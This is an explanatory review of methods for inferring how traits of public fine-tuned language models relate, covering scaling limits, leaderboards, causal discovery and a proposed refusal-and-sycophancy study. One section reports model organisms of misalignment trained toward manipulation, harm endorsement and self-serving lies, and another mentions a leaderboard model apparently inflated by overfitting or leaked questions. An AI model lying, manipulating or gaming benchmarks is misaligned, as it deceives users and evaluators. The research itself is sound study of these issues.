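*Prescriptive Scaling* mainly aims to estimate the best score that people can reliably reach by fine-tuning a base model of a given size and training budget. It combines about 5,000 models from the leaderboard with about 2,000 that the researchers tested themselves. The main text gives 2,400 for the new set, but the breakdown by family adds up to 1,346. The new models date from April 2024 to March 2026, so many appeared after the leaderboard had closed.

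Zhang and colleagues give every derivative the computation that went into training its base model, C, and take the logarithm, z = log₁₀ C. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the scores on each test:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

Here y₀ is the floor, L is the height from floor to ceiling, a sets the position of the rise, and β ≥ 0 sets its steepness. About 98% of models should score below the curve, so the fitting procedure penalises a model above it much more heavily than one below it. A score 0.10 above the curve adds a penalty of 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098, while a score 0.10 below adds only 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002.

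Zhang and colleagues chose the 98th percentile over the maximum because a few extreme models would otherwise determine the curve. One upload, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH. The next best derivatives of the same base model scored 36% and 8%. The researchers don't explain this model's scores, but they mention overfitting and leaked questions as general possibilities.

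A model like that can also dominate a correlation. The leaderboard data contain at least 47 derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B. If 46 of them had unrelated scores on two tests, and the other scored ten standard deviations above the rest on both, the correlation across all 47 would be 0.68.

To see whether the limits hold over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the second version's models into four periods, the first running up to June 2024 and the other three covering one quarter each through March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and checked how many models in the next fell below it.

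| Test | Estimated limit at 10²⁴ operations | From one period to the next |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8% | Rose early, then steadier |
| BBH | 70.0% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% | Rose |
| GPQA | 42.4% | Stable |
| MuSR | 53.5% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Stable |

On the four stable tests, the share of new models that scored below the old curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Those curves also held for most of the newly tested models. Mathematics was the main exception, and its limit rose mostly for base models with large training budgets.

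In a separate analysis by number of parameters, the estimated limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the combined data to 94% at the end on MATH, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Base models were already close to the fine-tuned limit on MMLU-Pro but well below it on MATH and IFEval, so fine-tuning seems to add much more to mathematics and instruction-following than to knowledge.

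The dataset contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. All derivatives of one base model share the same value of C, and only 26 base models have ten or more derivatives in any one period. Most of the newly tested models were the most liked ones on the hub that the testing software could run, which biases the sample toward popular models. The stable limits also describe only the top of the distribution, so a constant 98th percentile doesn't imply a constant correlation between two tests.

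### What a single period can show

The correlation between two skills can change because uploaders adopt a new recipe, even if the link between the skills stays the same. Suppose knowledge and mathematics scores each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Then half of all uploaders, chosen regardless of their models' knowledge, start using a dataset that raises mathematics scores by two standard deviations. The variance of the mathematics scores rises to 1 + 0.25 × 2² = 2 while the covariance stays at 0.6, so the correlation falls to 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.42. Once everyone uses the dataset, the correlation returns to 0.6.

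Such transitions happened on the first leaderboard. When Zhang and colleagues divided its models into four periods, attainable scores on GSM8K and TruthfulQA jumped between the first and second, and scores on all the tests had levelled off by the third. During the second period, some uploaders had found ways to score well on both GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and others perhaps had not. A study of that period could therefore have found a link between truthfulness and mathematics that later weakened as more uploaders caught up and scores bunched near the ceiling.

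It is better to calculate the correlation between two traits separately within each tree and period, then check whether it persists, than to combine all the periods. Any two scores that rise over time will correlate when periods are combined, as Krakauer noted about companies' own models. If the correlation appears only while a particular dataset is popular, the dataset is the more likely explanation.

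Scale explains only part of the differences between models. Zhang and colleagues found that three components account for about 95% of the variation across the six tests in the leaderboard's second version, but only the first clearly rises with computation. The other two must reflect something other than scale, and uploaders' fine-tuning choices are an obvious candidate. None of the six tests measures refusal or honesty, so the data can't show whether dispositions change along with those components.

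### The UGI Leaderboard

Public rankings of dispositions are much rarer. DontPlanToEnd's *UGI-Leaderboard* (UGI stands for "uncensored general intelligence") ranks community models on how willing they are to answer sensitive questions and how much they know. Six months after the project began, its only contributor had revised it 331 times and kept the results in one public 63-kilobyte data file.

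The questions are secret, so uploaders cannot easily train on them. But outsiders also cannot check whether the questions on willingness overlap with those on knowledge, how the maintainer marks evasive answers, or whether another person would give the same marks. Makers of uncensored models still compete for places on the leaderboard, and someone who submits several versions can learn from the scores which recipe does better.

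Models are added to the leaderboard mostly by request. When BigHuggyD joked in *Is it just me* about the maintainer stopping, the maintainer replied that they were waiting for a new base model worth testing with many fine-tunes. They had no time to test hundreds of models but would gladly test individual ones that people recommended. The sample therefore over-represents the model families that were popular when the maintainer was active and, within those families, the fine-tunes that someone liked enough to recommend.

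If people recommend models for being either very willing or very knowledgeable, this selection would lower the correlation between the two traits. The test itself could raise it, because a refusal hides whether the model could have answered correctly. Suppose two models would each get 60% of the questions right if they answered all of them, but one answers half and the other answers 90%. If refusals count as wrong, their knowledge scores would be 0.5 × 60 = 30% and 0.9 × 60 = 54%, a gap that comes entirely from willingness.

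A researcher could reduce this problem by measuring knowledge with an ordinary test that models rarely refuse, and using the UGI data only for willingness. Where the leaderboard includes both a fine-tune and its parent, the researcher could also compare how they changed. This would still cover only recommended models, so it would be worth testing a random sample of fine-tunes from the same trees on public questions, to see whether the pattern holds among models that nobody submitted to a leaderboard.

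## Can cause and effect be inferred from public fine-tunes?

Correcting for ancestry, copies and selection makes a correlation between two traits more trustworthy, but it doesn't show whether training one trait would change the other. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) came closest to answering that question with public models. It applied a method for finding causes to scores from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, so its results concern skills and not dispositions.

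### Sorting the models by ancestor

The data covered 4,576 models. The leaderboard's "base model" column often listed another fine-tune, so Jin and colleagues worked out each model's original base model from its name, architecture and number of parameters. They left out 1,216 models whose original base model they couldn't identify with confidence. Their causal analysis covered over 1,500 of the rest.

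They first ran principal component analysis separately on the fine-tunes of each of the eight most common base models. The main components were nearly the same for five of these (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) but clearly different for Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Test scores that rise together among one base model's fine-tunes therefore may not rise together among another's.

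Mixing the trees also made predictions worse. In one trial, the researchers hid half the scores on three tests and estimated the missing ones for fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B. The typical error was 7.0 points when they used only the 332 fine-tunes of that model, but 12.4 when they used the whole leaderboard.

### Hidden abilities and the links between them

Jin and colleagues suppose that three hidden abilities, z, lie behind the six test scores, x. Each ability is a weighted sum of the scores:

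z = Hx

H is a table of weights that is the same for every base model. Among the fine-tunes of one base model, each ability depends on the abilities that cause it, plus noise:

zᵢ = Σ wⱼᵢ zⱼ + εᵢ

The sum runs over the causes of ability i, and wⱼᵢ is the strength of the link from ability j. The noise term εᵢ is a fine-tune's direct effect on ability i. Links can be stronger in one base model than in another, but they cannot form a loop. If an arrow runs from instruction following to mathematics, a fine-tune that directly improved only instruction following would also change mathematics, but the reverse would not hold.

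Rearranging this equation gives the noise terms as weighted sums of the abilities, ε = Bₖz, where Bₖ contains the link strengths for base model k. Because z = Hx,

ε = BₖHx = Mₖx

The researchers know the scores x. They have to find Mₖ for each base model and then split it into Bₖ and H.

Independent component analysis can find Mₖ by searching for weighted sums of the scores that are statistically independent, so that knowing one sum doesn't help you predict the others. This works only if the noise terms are independent and don't follow bell curves. If they followed bell curves, many different sets of sums would be equally independent, and the analysis couldn't identify the right one.

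### Why several base models are needed

Take an invented case with two tests and two abilities, where

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ + 3x₂

Suppose ability z₁ affects ability z₂ with strength 1 in base model A and strength 2 in base model B. Nothing affects z₁, so its noise term is z₁ itself. The noise term of z₂ is z₂ minus the effect of z₁, so it is z₂ − z₁ in A and z₂ − 2z₁ in B.

| Noise term | Base model A | Base model B |
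|---|---|---|
| ε₁ | 2x₁ + x₂ | 2x₁ + x₂ |
| ε₂ | −x₁ + 2x₂ | −3x₁ + x₂ |

Independent component analysis returns these sums without labels. With only base model A, a researcher could not tell which of the two sums belonged to the cause, or whether the abilities were linked at all. When A and B are compared, only 2x₁ + x₂ appears in both. It must belong to the ability that has no cause, so that ability affects the other. If the link had the same strength in A and B, both sums would match and the direction would again be unknown.

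Even with two base models, the data don't determine what z₂ is. If a researcher defined it as −x₁ + 2x₂ instead, the link would have strength 0 in A and 1 in B, and the fit would be just as good. The data show that the link is stronger in B by 1, but not whether it exists in A. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) proves that some ambiguity of this kind is basically unavoidable. For linear models, data from several environments (here, base models) determine the causal graph, but the hidden variables remain partly mixed together.

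### How the algorithm works

With more abilities, the algorithm needs at least as many base models as abilities. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Run independent component analysis on the fine-tunes of each base model to get Mₖ, whose rows are in an unknown order.
2. Choose an order for the rows of each Mₖ. From each row, subtract the part that earlier rows already account for. If the order is right, what remains of a given row points in the same direction in every base model, and that direction gives a row of H.
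3. Find the link strengths Bₖ that bring BₖH as close as possible to Mₖ.
4. Repeat for every combination of orders and keep the one whose noise terms are closest to independent.

Three abilities can be ordered in six ways, so four base models give 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations to try.

The algorithm allows every earlier ability to affect every later one, so it always returns an order and doesn't test whether each of these effects exists. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that two abilities could be correlated without either causing the other, and that their method doesn't handle this case.

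### General reasoning, then instructions, then mathematics

Jin and colleagues tried the algorithm on subsets of the five similar base models and kept the four that fitted best, leaving out Qwen2-7B. The abilities could be defined in more than one way, so they chose definitions that made each one resemble a single test as closely as possible. The first ability was closest to BBH (reasoning), the second to IFEval (instruction following) and the third to MATH Level 5. The table gives the strength of each link.

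| Base model | Reasoning to instructions | Reasoning to mathematics | Instructions to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | −0.20 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | −0.22 | 0.54 |

On this account, better general reasoning improves instruction following, which improves mathematics, and the second effect is about twice as strong in Qwen as in Llama.

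The abilities' names don't fully describe what they contain. The instruction-following ability gives IFEval a weight of 0.93 and MATH a weight of 0.77, so it will tend to predict the MATH score that it partly consists of. If IFEval and MATH were unrelated and equally variable, regressing MATH on this mixture would give a slope of 0.77/(0.93² + 0.77²) = 0.53, close to the Qwen figures. The algorithm shouldn't produce such a mixture from unrelated scores if its assumptions hold, but the link strengths clearly aren't the effect of IFEval on MATH. As Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The third pillar of causal analysis?*, researchers do not yet understand well how to evaluate hidden variables found this way.

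Jin and colleagues use a coefficient to measure how far the noise terms are from independent. It is 0 when the independence assumption holds exactly, and it was between 0.02 and 0.04 for the four base models. However, the coefficient averages squared numbers, so it can be small even when the dependence is substantial. In Llama-3-8B, the noise terms for instruction following and mathematics have variances of 0.56 and 0.80 and a covariance of 0.26. Their correlation is 0.26/√(0.56 × 0.80) = 0.39, a substantial departure from independence.

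### Does the order survive other choices of models?

When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the first ability changed from general reasoning to a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills. They found that two rows of the Mₖ tables could serve as the first ability with similar errors, so the algorithm might choose either, and they saw no good argument for preferring one. The new base models had only 65 and 94 fine-tunes, compared with more than 150 for each of the original four, which may have added to the uncertainty.

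The link from instruction following to mathematics was more stable. With six base models, its strength ranged from 0.41 to 0.57 in the Qwen models and from 0.12 to 0.19 in the Llama models. The Llama links had roughly halved but remained positive and weaker than Qwen's.

In another check, the researchers removed fine-tunes whose average score was below that of their base model. They report the same overall pattern, with a worse fit. But the link from reasoning to instruction following fell from 2.76 to 0.59 in Llama-3-8B and from 1.70 to −0.18 in Qwen2.5-14B. The link from instruction following to mathematics no longer had the same sign in all four base models. Damaged fine-tunes that do badly on everything may therefore account for part of the original result. The filter itself could also have caused these changes, because removing models with low averages lowers the correlations between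 tests.

A good fit doesn't guarantee a sensible causal order either. Jin and colleagues applied the method to three mathematics subjects within MMLU and got a coefficient of only 0.02, which indicates a good fit. But college mathematics came out as the cause of elementary and high-school mathematics, which they call counterintuitive.

They also analysed the leaderboard's first version, which included TruthfulQA. The fit was at least as good as in the main analysis, and the causal order ran from truthfulness to general reasoning to mathematics. Taken literally, this would mean that training a model to be more truthful improves its reasoning. This is the paper's only result about something close to a disposition, but TruthfulQA scores also reflect ability and test questions that leaked into training data.

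### Testing one link by training

Jin and colleagues tested whether instruction following affects mathematical performance by training base models on about 500 prompts from IFEval, with answers written by GPT-4, and measuring their IFEval and MATH scores before and after. The MATH scores are more informative than the rise in IFEval scores, because the training prompts came from the IFEval test itself.

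The last column of the table, calculated for this reference, shows the rise in MATH that the causal graph predicts. It is the gain on IFEval multiplied by 0.93 (the weight of IFEval in the instruction-following ability) and by the strength of the link to mathematics. For Llama-3-8B, this gives 38 × 0.93 × 0.27 = 9.5 points. The graph's full prediction would be somewhat higher, because MATH is also part of the instruction-following ability.

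| Model | IFEval before and after (%) | MATH before and after (%) | Predicted rise in MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12 and 50 | 5 and 5 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 and 50 | 23 and 28 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 and 55 | 29 and 32 | 9.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 and 63 | 13 and 12 | outside the graph |

MATH scores rose in the two Qwen models but not in Llama or Gemma. Jin and colleagues point out that a larger effect in Qwen agrees with their graph. However, Qwen gained only a third to a half of what the graph predicts, and Llama gained nothing. The training may have hidden part of the effect by damaging some mathematical skill, but then it would not have tested one link in isolation. Each model also has only one published figure, with no range across repeated runs.

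The experiment tested only one causal link, from instruction following to mathematics. Training on BBH barely improved BBH scores, so the researchers could not test how reasoning affects the other abilities. They also found it hard to improve mathematics without harming other skills, so they did not test the reverse link.

### Better mathematics or better formatting?

Models can gain or lose points on MATH because of how they write their answers. Leaderboard staff explained in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* that the scoring program looked for a fixed phrase before the final answer and didn't count correct answers without it. They gave a similar reply in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*. In both cases, an instruct model had lost points because it didn't copy the format of the examples in the prompt.

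Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that in February 2025 staff used a better program to rescore all 3,751 models submitted by then. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the average MATH score rose by 4.66 points and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. The change in scoring alone caused that rise, which is about as large as the gains of 3 and 5 points in the Qwen experiment.

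Jin and colleagues had scores for more models than Hugging Face had rescored, so they probably collected the data after the correction. They tested their own fine-tunes separately, using software whose scores for the base models matched the leaderboard's. Their explanation for the link is partly about format, since a model has to understand the problem and present its answer correctly to get a mark. On the project page for *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), they acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from better instruction following instead of better mathematical reasoning.

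The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that instruction training can raise a Qwen model's MATH score, but much weaker evidence that it improves mathematical ability. Having a checker or a person rescore the same answers while ignoring format could separate the two, because any gain that disappeared would have come from formatting.

The same problem would affect dispositions. For example, if training on short answers made a model's refusals easier for a judge to recognise, its measured refusal rate would rise even if it refused no more often than before.

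### How uploaders' choices can look like an arrow

Uploaders' choices can produce the same graph without any link between the abilities. Suppose instruction following and mathematics are unconnected inside the model. Each uploader trains on some amount A of mixed chat data, and every unit raises instruction following by 1 point and mathematics by 0.5. Each also adds an unrelated amount P of pure mathematics data, and every unit of that raises mathematics by 1. The changes are

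instruction following = A

mathematics = 0.5A + P

Putting the first equation into the second gives

mathematics = 0.5 × instruction following + P

This is the equation for an arrow of strength 0.5 from instruction following to mathematics. Because A and P are independent, the algorithm would report a perfect fit. If people who fine-tune Qwen used chat data with more mathematics in it, adding 0.8 points per unit, the arrow would look stronger in Qwen. That difference between base models would even help the algorithm choose the arrow's direction. The noise terms would be independent, but they would describe datasets instead of abilities.

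If uploaders submit only fine-tunes with a high average, this selection makes the noise terms dependent on each other among the submitted models. Jin and colleagues do not describe a step for removing merges or near-copies.

Jin and colleagues discuss selection in a separate estimate of the average effect of fine-tuning on each test. After adjusting for the computation used to train the base model, they put this effect at +13.9 points on IFEval, +3.7 on MATH and −4.4 on MMLU-Pro. They warn that these figures are causal effects only if people fine-tune different base models for the same mixture of purposes. This condition fails if, for example, uploaders choose Qwen for mathematics because it responds well. They consider the assumption hard to defend in practice and leave the problem open.

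According to the project page, the stable link between instruction following and mathematics reduces the concern that the graph reflects selection. Analysing each base model separately does prevent Qwen's popularity from creating the link. But adding more base models can't rule out a habit that uploaders share. If they mix instructions and mathematics in their data for every base model, the arrow will appear for all of them.

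### A population made on purpose

Researchers who choose the training data themselves avoid this problem. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) made 56 fine-tunes of seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They were studying Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy, which are antisocial personality traits in people. Of the seven models, only Llama 3.3 70B Instruct is open-weight.

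The training data were psychological questionnaires. For each trait, the model learned to strongly agree or strongly disagree with each statement, whichever gave the higher score. The Machiavellian set had only 36 statements, and a set that combined all three traits had about 140. The researchers also made "light" versions of all four sets, with the same statements and the opposite answers, so they made eight fine-tunes of each of the seven models.

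Lulla and colleagues then tested the models on a different personality questionnaire, an empathy scale, 20 moral dilemmas and six situations in which the model could lie. The table gives average scores for the original models and three groups of fine-tunes. The personality and empathy scores run from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Original | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
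| Machiavellianism | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 |
| Narcissism | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 |
| Psychopathy | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 |
| Taking no pleasure in others' pain | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 |
| Recognising others' feelings | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
| Harm endorsed when it serves no greater good | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% |
| Harm endorsed for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% |
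| Self-serving lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

Training on any one trait raised all three. The narcissistic models gained more on psychopathy (1.20 points) than on narcissism (1.04). Moral choices and lying also got worse in every group. The ability to recognise others' feelings was an exception to the general decline, and it rose in the narcissistic models. Lulla and colleagues had found similar patterns in a study of 318 people, where those who scored high on narcissism also tended to score higher on this kind of empathy.

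The light models are the most useful part of the design. They were fine-tuned on the same statements in the same format but scored lower than the original models on all three personality traits. The shifts therefore can't be a side effect of fine-tuning in general. The content of the answers must have caused them, which no correlation among public uploads could establish.

It is less clear that the traits are entangled, because the questionnaires overlap in meaning. The Machiavellian set trained models to reject the idea that there is no excuse for lying. The psychopathy set trained them to deny feeling sorry for homeless people, which is close to training low empathy directly. The training data therefore already included several of the traits that later changed together. The narcissism set has fewer statements of this kind, though it includes one about finding it easy to manipulate people.

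The training examples also included a system prompt instructing the model to simulate a personality profile for research, so the fine-tunes may have learned to play a part. They followed other instructions poorly because training had made them favor short answers too strongly, and all the tests required a number or a choice between two options. Results varied widely among models, and the significance tests treated several hundred test runs as independent although they came from only seven original models. Testing the same fine-tunes in long, ordinary conversations would show whether the shift goes beyond questionnaires.

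### A study design for dispositions

A study could use public fine-tunes to find which traits change together under the data that people actually use, and planned training to test what a particular change in the data does. Suppose the question is whether training a model to refuse less also makes it more sycophantic. No published study of dispositions seems to have taken all of the following steps.

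1. Fix the sampling frame. On a set date, list every fine-tune in twenty trees and draw fifty at random from each. Write down the rule for excluding broken models before testing any. This removes the bias towards popular models, but models that people deleted or never uploaded will still be missing.
2. Remove copies. Keep one version of each set of weights and analyse merges separately. One much-copied fine-tune can then no longer dominate the correlation. Fine-tunes that share training data will still resemble each other, even across trees.
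3. Verify parents. Compare each fine-tune's weights with those of every plausible parent instead of trusting the label. This prevents false changes from parent, although it won't reveal the training data, and some parents will have disappeared.
4. Test all models in one setup. Use the same prompts, system prompt and software for every fine-tune and parent, and repeat each test. This removes differences in scoring and reduces noise. A judge that makes related mistakes on both traits could still link them, so refusal and sycophancy should have different judges, or sycophancy a test with fixed answers.
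5. Estimate within trees. Calculate each model's change from parent, then the correlation inside each tree. Differences between companies' models no longer affect the result, but bundled data and uploaders' decisions about what to publish still do.
6. Predict held-out trees. Fit the relationship on fifteen trees and use it to predict changes in sycophancy in the other five. Zhang and colleagues did something similar over time when they fitted score limits to earlier models and checked them on later ones. A chance pattern in a few trees will usually fail this test. A pattern that comes from a popular dataset will pass if people used the dataset in all twenty trees, so the researcher should also hold out whole datasets where their names are known.
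7. Retrain on chosen data. Take several of the parents and train each on data that teach it to comply with requests it used to refuse, with no flattery in the answers. Train matched versions on the same requests with refusals as answers. Because the researcher assigns the data, uploaders' choices can't explain a difference in sycophancy between the two.

The retraining step needs repeated runs, since a safety score can vary by several points with the random seed alone. If runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 4 points, eight runs of each version give a standard error of 4 × √(2/8) = 2 points for the difference between the versions' mean scores. A true difference of 5 points would then usually be detectable in a single parent model. The researcher should also check that refusal changed, and run the reverse experiment by training on flattery and measuring refusal.

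Comparing the public fine-tunes with the retrained models would show how much of the public pattern a link between the traits inside the model could explain. Suppose each 10-point fall in refusal goes with a 6-point rise in sycophancy among public fine-tunes, but only a 2-point rise in the retrained models. A link inside the model could then account for about a third of the public pattern, and the rest would probably come from bundled data or selection.

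Some errors would remain after all seven steps. The chosen answers might teach a third trait, such as a friendlier tone, that raises sycophancy without any direct link to refusal. The result would also apply only to the parents and training methods in the experiment. Jin and colleagues' instruction training raised MATH scores in two Qwen models but not in Llama or Gemma, so a study that retrained only one family could easily reach the wrong general conclusion.
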